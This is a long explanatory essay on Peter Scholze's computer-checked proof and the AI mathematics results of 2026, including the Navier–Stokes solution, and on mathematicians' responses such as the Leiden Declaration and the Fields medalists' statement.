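Scholze wrote in the challenge that he had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof. Study groups around the world were reading his notes on condensed mathematics, but as far as he knew, all of them had stopped before this part. Other mathematicians would use the theorem without reading its proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed for a long time. Another reason he gave was that he can be persuasive when he is wrong. He had once had a full proof of the weight-monodromy conjecture that convinced some top mathematicians before a fatal mistake was found.

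### Why the proof was hard to hold in mind

The core of the argument is Theorem 9.4 in Scholze's lecture notes. It replaces the real numbers with series that have whole-number coefficients and follows a long chain of maps between spaces. Whenever a map sends an element to zero, the proof has to find an element one stage earlier that maps to it, and limit that element's size. The limits depend on constants, which depend on other constants from earlier in an induction. A reader has to follow abstract algebra and numerical estimates at the same time, and a constant that turned out somewhat worse than expected could invalidate the whole argument. Scholze later said he had been unable to keep all the objects in his "RAM", a computer's working memory.

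Johan Commelin, a mathematician in Freiburg, led the formalization. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he had worried that his colleagues would shrug after a year or two of work because Scholze had already proved the theorem. He therefore asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the work's importance, and Scholze responded with the challenge. In *liquid tensor experiment*, Commelin (2021) reported that by 20 January 2021 he, Adam Topaz and Buzzard had formalized the statement of the goal. He split the remaining work into two strands that people could pursue independently, one of which was to prove Theorem 9.4.

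The group coordinated its work with a *blueprint*, a detailed version of the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Commelin and Patrick Massot made it by editing and expanding Scholze's lecture notes (Scholze, 2023, *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment*). Contributors could then take on single lemmas, as in Tao's project. Commelin's slides, *Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2023), list eleven members of the Lean community besides Scholze and add "many others".

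The group finished the Lean proof of Theorem 9.4, the part Scholze had doubted, at the end of May 2021. Commelin and Topaz announced the complete formal proof on 14 July 2022, after the group had also formalized the surrounding theory, including condensed abelian groups and Ext.

### What Scholze learned

In a follow-up post on Buzzard's blog in June 2021, Scholze reported that the proof was correct apart from the usual slight imprecisions, one of which had worried him for a day. When mathematicians divide one space by another, they define the size of a new element as the lower limit of the sizes of all the old elements it represents. There may be no old element of exactly that size, just as no number in the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … equals its lower limit, 0. The written proof did not account for this. The repair was small, but this was exactly the kind of oversight he had feared, and he thought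 an ordinary reader would probably have missed it.

Scholze also learned why his proof worked. When he issued the challenge, he did not understand why the argument had to move from the real numbers to series with whole-number coefficients. The team had to formalize a good deal of convex geometry for one of the lemmas, which made him realise that this move turns a non-convex problem over the real numbers into a convex problem over the integers. Commelin's group also simplified the argument by replacing an auxiliary construction that relied on difficult results from topology with a more explicit one.

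Lean helped with the memory problem too. It displays what remains to be proved at each point, so Commelin could work through Theorem 9.4 while seeing only a step or two ahead. Scholze concluded that Lean had both certified the proof and helped people understand it.

### Checking a proof and finding one

Scholze's enthusiasm in 2021 is compatible with his refusal in 2026, because Lean only checked his proof. According to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Lean's kernel, the part that does the checking, is a small piece of code, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages so that they can use one to find bugs in another. The kernel follows fixed logical rules, whereas an AI model is statistical and can produce a plausible step that is false. But the kernel cannot come up with a proof. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment,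 Scholze and Clausen had found the argument, and people wrote the formal version.

The two jobs overlap somewhat, because whoever formalizes a paper has to supply the steps it skips. Commelin's group did mathematics when it replaced Scholze's auxiliary construction, and Scholze learned about convexity because people had to work through a lemma he would normally have cited.

By the time of the radio interview, this human labour was no longer always necessary. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude formalized the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, building on libraries that people had written. Humans set priorities and offered encouragement, but Anthropic reports that they wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. If such a system had existed in 2020, Scholze could have been certain of his proof within weeks. He might have waited longer to learn why it worked,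 since he learned that from the people formalizing it.

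## AI results in mathematics from May to October 2026

Mathematicians had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem when Claude formalized it. From May 2026, AI models also settled questions that nobody had been able to answer. OpenAI produced most of the best-known results before Scholze's interview, and the first of them is about points on a flat surface.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 unit apart. Nine points in a row with gaps of 1 unit give 8 such pairs, and nine points in a 3 × 3 grid with the same spacing give 12. In general, a row of n points gives n − 1 pairs, and a large square grid gives about 2n.

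The grid can have more pairs of points at a distance other than 1. A grid point has at most four others at distance 1 but up to 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight possible directions. A 100 × 100 grid has 19,800 pairs at distance 1 and 72,144 at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts the pairs in the second group at distance 1.

With larger numbers of this kind, Erdős obtained about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The number of partners per point increases without limit, but C/log log n falls towards 0 as n grows, so the increase is slower than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that the number of pairs is at most a constant times n^(4/3), and nobody has lowered that exponent since.

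On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above 0. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton showed that 0.014 works. The gain is tiny for any set of points anyone could draw, since n^0.014 doubles only when n grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹. But the conjecture was about what happens as n grows without limit, and for any fixed δ above 0, n^(1 + δ) eventually exceeds the number of pairs in Erdős's grid.

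The companion paper *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* explains the argument and includes reactions from its nine authors, among them Alon and Bloom. The argument starts from Erdős's grid, whose points can be written as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some primes split into factors in the Gaussian integers, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a number of size √65. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, which is one of the 16 steps. Using more primes gives more steps but also makes them longer, so the grid has to be larger, which limits what Erdős could achieve.

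The natural improvement is to replace the Gaussian integers with a richer number system. Sawin explains that this looks hopeless because the calculation gives Erdős's bound again for any one system, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters. The model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems of the right kind, in which the same prime splits into more and more factors.

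These systems have many dimensions, while the problem is about the plane, so their points have to be flattened onto it, like the corners of a cube drawn on paper. If all 12 edges of the drawn cube have length 1 on the page, its 8 corners give 12 pairs at distance 1. Flattening a cube of f dimensions gives 2^f points, each with f partners at distance 1. In the model's systems, each added dimension multiplies the number of points and the number of partners by fixed factors, so the number of partners grows much faster than in the cube. If every dimension multiplied the partners by ten and the points by a million, each of the n points would have about n^(1/6) partners. Points near the edge have fewer, and the proof has to show that this loss doesn't cancel the gain. A theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published in 1964 implies that suitable systems exist in arbitrarily high dimensions.

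### What mathematicians made of it

Timothy Gowers at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening considering that it might soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he did not say that this had happened.

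Arul Shankar read the model's recorded reasoning and thought it showed original ideas. The model tried many approaches quickly, mostly looking for a counterexample, and worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample himself and had thought of systems of growing dimension, but he found them "very scary" to work with.

Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the experts behind the companion paper could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's. But nobody had a reason to bring them together, since most people thought Erdős was right. She also warned that the result does not show how often AI had claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI had given the model a collection of Erdős problems, and this was one that it solved.

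### The Jacobian conjecture and ten more problems

On 19 July Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the *Jacobian conjecture* that he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture is about maps that send each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map magnifies volumes near each point. According to Terence Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the conjecture is that a map whose determinant is a constant other than 0 must have an inverse.

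The counterexample fits in a social media post, and Aragon (2026), in *One Tiny Map*, writes it out:

F(x, y, z) = ((1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone who can multiply fractions can check this in a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the counterexample with a second proof assistant, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

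About two weeks later OpenAI announced that another internal model had solved ten more open problems. One of them concerns networks, as in Erdős's colouring argument. If every two points are linked and each link has one of k colours, the problem is to find how many points are needed to force a triangle of a single colour. The answer is 6 for two colours and 17 for three. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model proved that the number grows faster than exponentially with k. Another result was on quantum games, which Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, says he worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. He wrote that this batch felt personal in a way that earlier announcements had not.

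Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had also tried other major problems without success and had not "yet" solved a Millennium problem. A little over five weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had solved one.

### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each place and time, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an external force such as gravity. The main equation is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, for a small parcel of fluid. The left side is the parcel's acceleration, and the right side adds up the pressure force, the friction between neighbouring parcels and the external force. The condition ∇ · u = 0 means the fluid does not compress.

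A solution *blows up* if the speed grows without bound within a finite time. The much simpler equation dy/dt = y² shows how. If y starts at 1, the solution is y = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 at t = 0.5 and 10 at t = 0.9, and has no value at t = 1. The term (u · ∇)u in the fluid equations also multiplies the velocity by itself, in a sense, but viscosity smooths out differences in speed. The question was whether viscosity always prevents a blow-up. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalized sense, but he did not show that they stay smooth.

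A blow-up would mean that the equations stop describing the fluid at that point. It would not mean that water can move infinitely fast, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous, while a real fluid consists of molecules.

The official description of the prize problem, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, contains four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. In statements A and B, a fluid that starts smoothly, with no external force, stays smooth forever. In C and D, which allow a smooth external force, some flow breaks down. A and C are about unbounded space, and B and D are about flows that repeat in space. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof of C and D. This does not refute A or B, so it leaves open whether a flow can break down with no external force.

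The force has to be smooth because the problem would otherwise be too easy. One can take almost any motion that blows up, insert it into the equations and calculate which force would produce it. Normally that force becomes infinite too, and the fluid breaks down only because of it. In OpenAI's solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, becoming ever thinner and faster. The other terms in the equation become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. The fluid starts at rest, and its energy stays finite.

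The physicist Matt Strassler was less impressed than most in a late October post collected by Planet Musings (2026). He wrote that some would object to an assumption in the version OpenAI solved, presumably the external force, and that finding a counterexample is much easier than proving that none exists. Early rumours had suggested that OpenAI had solved the equations themselves, which would have meant understanding turbulence. He considered the actual result far smaller, though still impressive.

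### Eighty-eight hours

OpenAI says its staff heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They set a new model, still in training, to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Groups of agents received different versions of each problem, so some tried to prove that fluids stay smooth and others that they can break down.

One of the easier problems was about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found that solutions of these equations can blow up without external force. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

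The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It had a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean. Work on Navier–Stokes had taken 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments a language model writes in. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

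### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published results on closely related problems shortly before midnight on 7 September, twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. He had worked on them with Alpöge, using models from several companies, including OpenAI. They showed that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth external force, and had a Lean-checked proof by 22 August. They wanted more time to write a readable version, but published early because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers, which he called "AI slop".

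Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI began working on Navier–Stokes after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. Quanta Magazine wrote that his statement also appeared to suggest that OpenAI's staff or agents might have had access to the work he and Alpöge had done with the company's models. Buckmaster said he did not know whether anyone had used the pair's data.

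OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw any of Alpöge and Buckmaster's work before publication, or that anyone looked at user data to solve the problem. It acknowledges that the rumour behind its effort turned out to be about the pair, and that they were first with the forced Euler result. It says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

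Both sides agree that news of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work prompted OpenAI's effort, but they disagree about whether any of the pair's mathematics also reached OpenAI. The Euler results are some evidence against direct copying, because OpenAI's agents solved the version without a force, while Buckmaster and Alpöge solved the version with one. This doesn't rule out that the model learned from their drafts during training, and outsiders have no way to check. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the dispute raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

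### Human strategy and brute force

Both teams relied heavily on a strategy by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine. Fefferman called the two the heroes of the story. Most researchers in the field had been looking for blow-ups with computer simulations and then proving that the numerical errors did not matter. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa began to develop a method that needs no computer. It combines an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a new solution that blows up. By 2023 he and Córdoba had done this for a version of the Euler equations. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so the method fell short of what the prize problem requires.

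The dispute over credit in the Deutschlandfunk item is about whether humans supplied the strategy. For Navier–Stokes they largely did, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had opened the path, and OpenAI's staff chose the problem, moved the agents and passed ideas between groups. But the agents took a step that the two specialists had not managed, and mathematicians usually give people full credit for such steps. Scholze's own work on the weight-monodromy conjecture began with a problem and a basic idea from his adviser, and the proof is still considered his.

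The agents must have dropped most possibilities without trying them and built on partial results, so "brute-force search" is a poor description of their work. Even if each of the 130 billion tokens had been a complete attempt at a proof, they would have covered the combinations of only about 37 yes-or-no choices, and a proof of this kind involves far more.

A better version of the objection is that a large search can partly replace insight. In his remarks on the unit distance problem, Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to find it. He noted that a short hint can always be replaced by trying every possible hint of that length. Ten thousand agents can replace more hints this way than a few people can. OpenAI also had one hint that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa lacked, because the rumour suggested that a Millennium problem was within reach.

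### Why the Clay Institute takes its time

Deutschlandfunk also noted that official recognition was still pending, which is little evidence of whether the proof is correct. Under the Clay Institute's rules, a solution must appear in a recognised outlet, normally a refereed journal, and then at least two years must pass and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it before the institute considers awarding the prize. Even if a journal had printed the Navier–Stokes proof on the day of the announcement, the institute could not have made a decision before September 2028. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010.

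The waiting period gives experts time to find mistakes that referees missed. A Lean check makes the wait less necessary, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the prize problem, and experts must be able to follow the written argument before they can accept it. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

### The release of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of results at once on GitHub, a website for sharing code. *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, in The Indian Express, reports 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. The taz gives 377 results, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) also counts 372 in *The Mathocalypse*. He called 6 October surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history.

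His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture, for as long as he had known her. The conjecture is about systems of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock with p hours. If all the equations can hold at once, a solution is easy to find, because choosing a value for one variable determines the others linked to it. Subhash Khot conjectured that if only 99% of the equations can hold at once, then for large enough p even satisfying 1% of them is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody knows one. The proof implies that for many optimization problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation method.

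Another result lowers the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers to roughly n^2.25, compared with n³ for the school method. The release also contained major progress on the Riemann hypothesis. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) highlights both, among other results.

This release weakened two of the reasons for playing down the earlier successes. In May, Gowers had taken comfort that the model had found a counterexample, but the Unique Games result is a proof. The Navier–Stokes effort took thousands of agents and human guidance, but nearly all of the October results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

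The company also disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems. If each group of results counts as one solved problem, the model solved about one in eleven. Wood had found this kind of context lacking in May. Without it, a list of successes makes a model look more reliable than it is.

OpenAI prompted the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was "open". The company was asking for answers to questions that people had already posed, so it is unsurprising that Scholze described the output as answers. The prompt would have been a poor test of whether the model could build a theory.

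Many of the proofs, but not all, came with Lean code, and OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts that had none. Aaronson wrote on 7 October that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. In messages that Aaronson published on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026), Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She then spent nearly all her time on it, working with Khot and other specialists and with GPT-6 Astra. She gave her first two talks explaining the proof in the last week of October, a few days after Scholze's interview.

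## Scholze's refusal to use AI and the declarations of 2026

Moshkovitz used one AI model to understand a proof that another had written. Scholze tries to avoid AI altogether in his own work. He had said so almost five months before the radio interview, in the press release for the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics. Silicon Reckoner (2026), a blog by the mathematician Michael Harris, published the press release on 2 June.

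Unlike the October news item, the press release quotes Scholze directly. He called the declaration "wonderful" and said that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics, so mathematics can thrive only in a community of human mathematicians. He said that in his experience ideas are like children and "must be nurtured and grow over the years". He does not want AI to educate his children, and he likewise thinks about his mathematical ideas without it. He also avoids reading AI-generated text when he can.

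At that point, OpenAI had disproved the unit distance conjecture thirteen days earlier, and the Jacobian and Navier–Stokes results had not yet appeared. His refusal in October was therefore not a reaction to that autumn's results. Only his emphasis had changed, from understanding and community in June to his own enjoyment in October.

Part of this attitude is much older. After Scholze won the Fields Medal in 2018, the journalist Wolfgang Pichler asked him in *Es ist unfassbar, jetzt selbst in dieser Reihe zu stehen* whether it was frustrating that perhaps ten to twenty people in the world could follow his work. Scholze answered that a small community has the advantage of calm, because people do not all rush to prove the same thing first and one can think it through and write it up in peace. He prefers doing mathematics with other people to competing against them. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes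 was nearly the opposite of this calm, collaborative approach. It began with a rumour and produced a proof within five days.

### The Leiden Declaration

The declaration came out of a conference in September 2025 at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, where about 60 people from ten countries discussed the mechanization of mathematics. One of the organisers was Johan Commelin, who had led the formalization of Scholze's proof. Over the next eight months, sixteen participants wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). One of them, the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, said he had probably never seen so much debate over such a short text, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*.

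The authors list five values of mathematical research and five ways in which AI threatens them:

| Value | Threat |
|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and explain why a statement is true. | AI produces plausible arguments whose errors are hard to spot, even in formalized proofs. |
| Results have human authors, who get the credit and answer for mistakes. | Models draw on published work without citing it properly. |
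| Anyone can in principle check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment. | Work with AI brings rewards for its own sake, which disadvantages people who lack access to it or refuse to use it. |
| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance. | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts before experts can evaluate them. |
| Research produces understanding and judgment, and mathematicians choose its direction. | Questions that suit the machines may crowd out those that experts consider important. |

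The authors therefore recommend that individual mathematicians disclose the tools they use, take full responsibility for correctness, look for the human sources behind an AI result and name only humans as authors. They want professional organisations to insist on peer review and to consider requiring a human description of the central arguments in any proof that AI has found. They ask governments to regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing facilities, and they ask companies that work with mathematicians to meet the standards mathematicians expect of each other.

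The declaration states that mathematicians have a choice about whether and how to adopt AI, and advises them to think about which tools to use, "or whether to use them at all". Jeremy Avigad, a central contributor to Lean, recommended it as a help in making that decision. The declaration allows for Scholze's refusal to use AI, but he goes considerably further than the text he endorsed.

His practice fits poorly with one part of the text, which encourages mathematicians to stay informed about what the new tools can do, "as appropriate to your interests and research". Somebody who avoids reading AI-generated text has to learn this mostly from other people. That matters little when he describes his own enjoyment, but more when he claims that AI has developed no new theory, because that is a judgment about AI's output. His phrase "as best as I can" leaves room for exceptions, so he may have read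 some of the important papers anyway or asked colleagues who had.

Some critics of the declaration thought mathematicians should embrace AI for its opportunities, while others felt the text did not go far enough, according to Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI*.

### The Fields medalists' statement

The second text was written much faster. After a week of discussions, 25 Fields medalists published it on 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. Tao (2026) reproduced the statement on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, with the full list of first signatories. They include Scholze, Pierre Deligne, whose conjecture Scholze partly proved, and Shigefumi Mori, who arranged Scholze's meeting with Mochizuki. Tao's signature surprised some people because, as Howlett (2026) recalled in *25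 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier.

The signers argue that the solution of a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians would then study those ideas, give talks about them and simplify them, often for years, until a student could learn them from a textbook. Solving problems is therefore "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. AI companies treat the number and fame of solved problems as a benchmark, so they optimise the proxy. The signers fear that if these companies produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, the solutions could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

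Scholze's career shows what they mean by fertile ground. Suppose a machine had settled the weight-monodromy conjecture a few years before his thesis with a long, unreadable proof. Rapoport would have had less reason to suggest the problem to a doctoral student, and perfectoid spaces might have come later or from somebody else. But the machine's proof might also have contained a good idea that mathematicians could have extracted and developed.

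June Huh, another signer, told Korea JoongAng Daily in *Fields Medalist June Huh questions AI's ability* that a good answer leads to a better question whether it comes from a person or from AI. But he objects that if everybody writes papers and nobody reads them, mathematicians could end up with more knowledge and less understanding.

The signers write that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine mathematical study. They direct their criticism at the companies and do not ask mathematicians to stop using AI. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which launched in the same week to protect mathematics "from the jaws of AI companies", is stricter. Its members publicly promise not to work for such companies and not to publish AI-generated text. A third promise, to abstain from AI in core mathematical activities, describes what Scholze does, but even this association makes it optional.

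### The argument from enjoyment and understanding

Scholze's reasons come down to two arguments. The argument from enjoyment is that people who like to think lose something when a machine thinks for them, even if its answer is correct. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who also signed the September statement, said that dropping someone on the summit of Mount Everest by air is very different from climbing it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, a reprint from The Economist. Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, said after the October release that she grieved for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her problem, not for the answer, according to Daily Maverick's *Has the kingdom of mathematics fallen?* (2026).

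The argument from understanding is that people learn things by working on a problem that they would not learn from being told the solution. Gowers (2026) gives a good example in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*. At about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. As he reconstructs it, he wrote down the differences between successive cubes and tried to see why none of them was itself a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. These numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. For fourth powers, the differences become constant at the fourth step, where they are all 24. For nth powers, the constant is n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

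The pattern did not help him with Fermat's theorem. But when a teacher later introduced difference sequences, he understood them much better than he would have without those hours of playing around. If somebody had handed him a proof of the theorem that he could read, he would probably have stopped trying before he noticed anything.

Gowers still did not sign. He had defended the problem-solvers in his essay on the two cultures, counts himself among them, and did not want to tell them that their temperament is wrong. This is a fair objection to Scholze's sentence in June, which gives all mathematical research a single goal. It does not apply to Scholze's remark in October, which was only about himself. If anything, the argument from enjoyment applies more strongly to problem-solvers, since AI is best at what they most like doing.

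### Using AI in order to understand

Many mathematicians share Scholze's desire to understand mathematics and use AI to do so. For Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter spoke with more than 20 mathematicians at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July. Many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work, at least in the near future. They most often used it to learn techniques from fields they did not know.

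Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether any of it applied to his research. Now he uses AI to find the relevant results, and he is more motivated to read them because he knows he needs them. He also uses it to fill gaps in his proofs, but only after he has a picture of the whole project and the methods. He wants AI to work on his ideas, not replace them. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez used ChatGPT to construct a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule, with special properties he needed for a larger project.

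It is hard to see what is wrong with this if the standard is human understanding, as Scholze said in June. He would presumably reply with his comparison to children. An idea changes while its owner lives with it, and a quick answer may cut that process short. But he introduced the comparison with the words "in my experience", and neither he nor the two declarations offer evidence that mathematicians who discuss their ideas with AI end up with worse ideas.

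Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, denies that the new proofs threaten understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested. Scholze can hardly dispute this, since he asked for a computer check of his theorem partly because other people would use it without reading the proof. But two people had understood that proof well enough to invent it, whereas hardly anyone had understood most of OpenAI's proofs when it published its results on 6 October. This does not worry Nguyen either, because he considers understanding "in some sense, a luxury", the view on which he and Scholze really disagree.

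The argument from understanding is thus a good reason to use AI carefully, but a much weaker reason to avoid it completely. To justify that, Scholze needs the argument from enjoyment, which is the one he gave on the radio.

### If AI becomes better than any mathematician

Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July and announced within hours that he would join OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" become robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do, and that he mostly wanted people to "grapple with that reality". He was sceptical of colleagues who expected AI to stay bad at building theories, pointing out that people had first said AI could talk but would never do mathematics, and then that it could win contests but would never do research. In September, according to Jackson in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, he founded an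 institute for the mathematics of AI safety with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, instead of joining OpenAI.

Richard Borcherds, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, said in a podcast in early November, after Scholze's interview, that AI was better than he was at everything, including research and teaching, and that he saw no reason for anyone to employ him. He named an exception or two, such as AI's weakness at developing new theories, but did not expect to keep any advantage for long, according to Krone's *Fields-Medaillist gibt zu*. In October he had told Berkeley's student newspaper that, at the present rate, there would be nothing human mathematicians could do better than AI in a few years, as Mint's *US Berkeley prof. stops grading students' homework over AI use* reports.

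These forecasts deserve to be taken seriously, because between May and October OpenAI went from announcing a single result to publishing hundreds at once. But even if Tsimerman and Borcherds are right, Scholze can go on enjoying his thoughts. Borcherds himself noted that there have always been mathematicians better than he was, and asked what is so bad about there now being n plus one of them instead of n. People who kept doing mathematics knowing that others were more talented can keep doing it knowing that a machine is. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal alongside Tsimerman and later signed the September statement, likewise expects the way people study mathematics to change but not the joy they get from it.

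Borcherds's formula leaves out an important difference in scale and speed. A more talented colleague works on a few problems at a time and usually takes months or years over them. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, and overnight it solved every major open problem that Duminil-Copin had ever mentioned in public. Duminil-Copin told a journalist that the company had annihilated his field of research.

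In *Requiem for a Field?*, a blog post about Tsimerman's decision, Peter Woit of Columbia University doubts that mathematics will turn out like chess. Chess is the usual reassuring example because people still play each other although computers beat them all. Mathematics could become more like a chess tournament in which everybody uses a program and some players don't admit it. Human chess survives partly because tournaments forbid computer help, and no such rule exists for proving theorems.

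### Are mathematicians defending themselves?

The Economist asked whether the medalists were "talking their own book", a finance phrase for recommending what one profits from. People who make their living from a rare skill have an obvious interest in warning against a machine that makes it common. Harris, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, considered it inevitable that "industry apologists" would accuse its supporters of acting mainly out of fear for their future, as he wrote in Silicon Reckoner's *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*.

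In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) does not accept the most cynical interpretations. He finds a similar future for economics disturbing and admits that his own status is at stake. Still, he expects AI to bring economics enormous benefits that economists mostly cannot foresee, and a profession asked to judge its own replacement would probably overlook them.

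Parts of the Leiden Declaration look like the rules of a guild, such as those reserving authorship for humans and asking funders to support mathematicians with independent laboratories and legal advice. Other parts make life harder for mathematicians, who would have to disclose their tools, search for uncredited sources and accept slower results. Self-interest does not make the arguments wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that everyone else loses when mathematicians understand less of their subject, and neither text has much. The charge of self-interest is weak against Scholze in particular, because he holds one of the most secure posts in mathematics and liked slow thinking before AI threatened mathematicians' work.

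M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, argues in Proofs and Prompts that the 25 medalists wasted a chance to push for a different system of rewards. His criticism does not depend on anybody's motives. He completely agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but universities judge young researchers by their lists of publications, and departments count papers and citations. He argues that it would be strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for producing it so efficiently.

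Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes one such system in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*. He suggests giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", like the credit new proofs have earned in the past. A mathematician could then build a career on making AI proofs understandable. In *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, a Dutch draft plan for mathematics with AI, Brune and van Erven (2026) likewise want AI to strengthen human understanding. They add that the joy of discovery matters because it helps keep mathematics something that students and researchers want to do. If they are right, Scholze's private reason has some public importance, because mathematics needs people who understand it and must first attract them.

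### Who can afford to refuse

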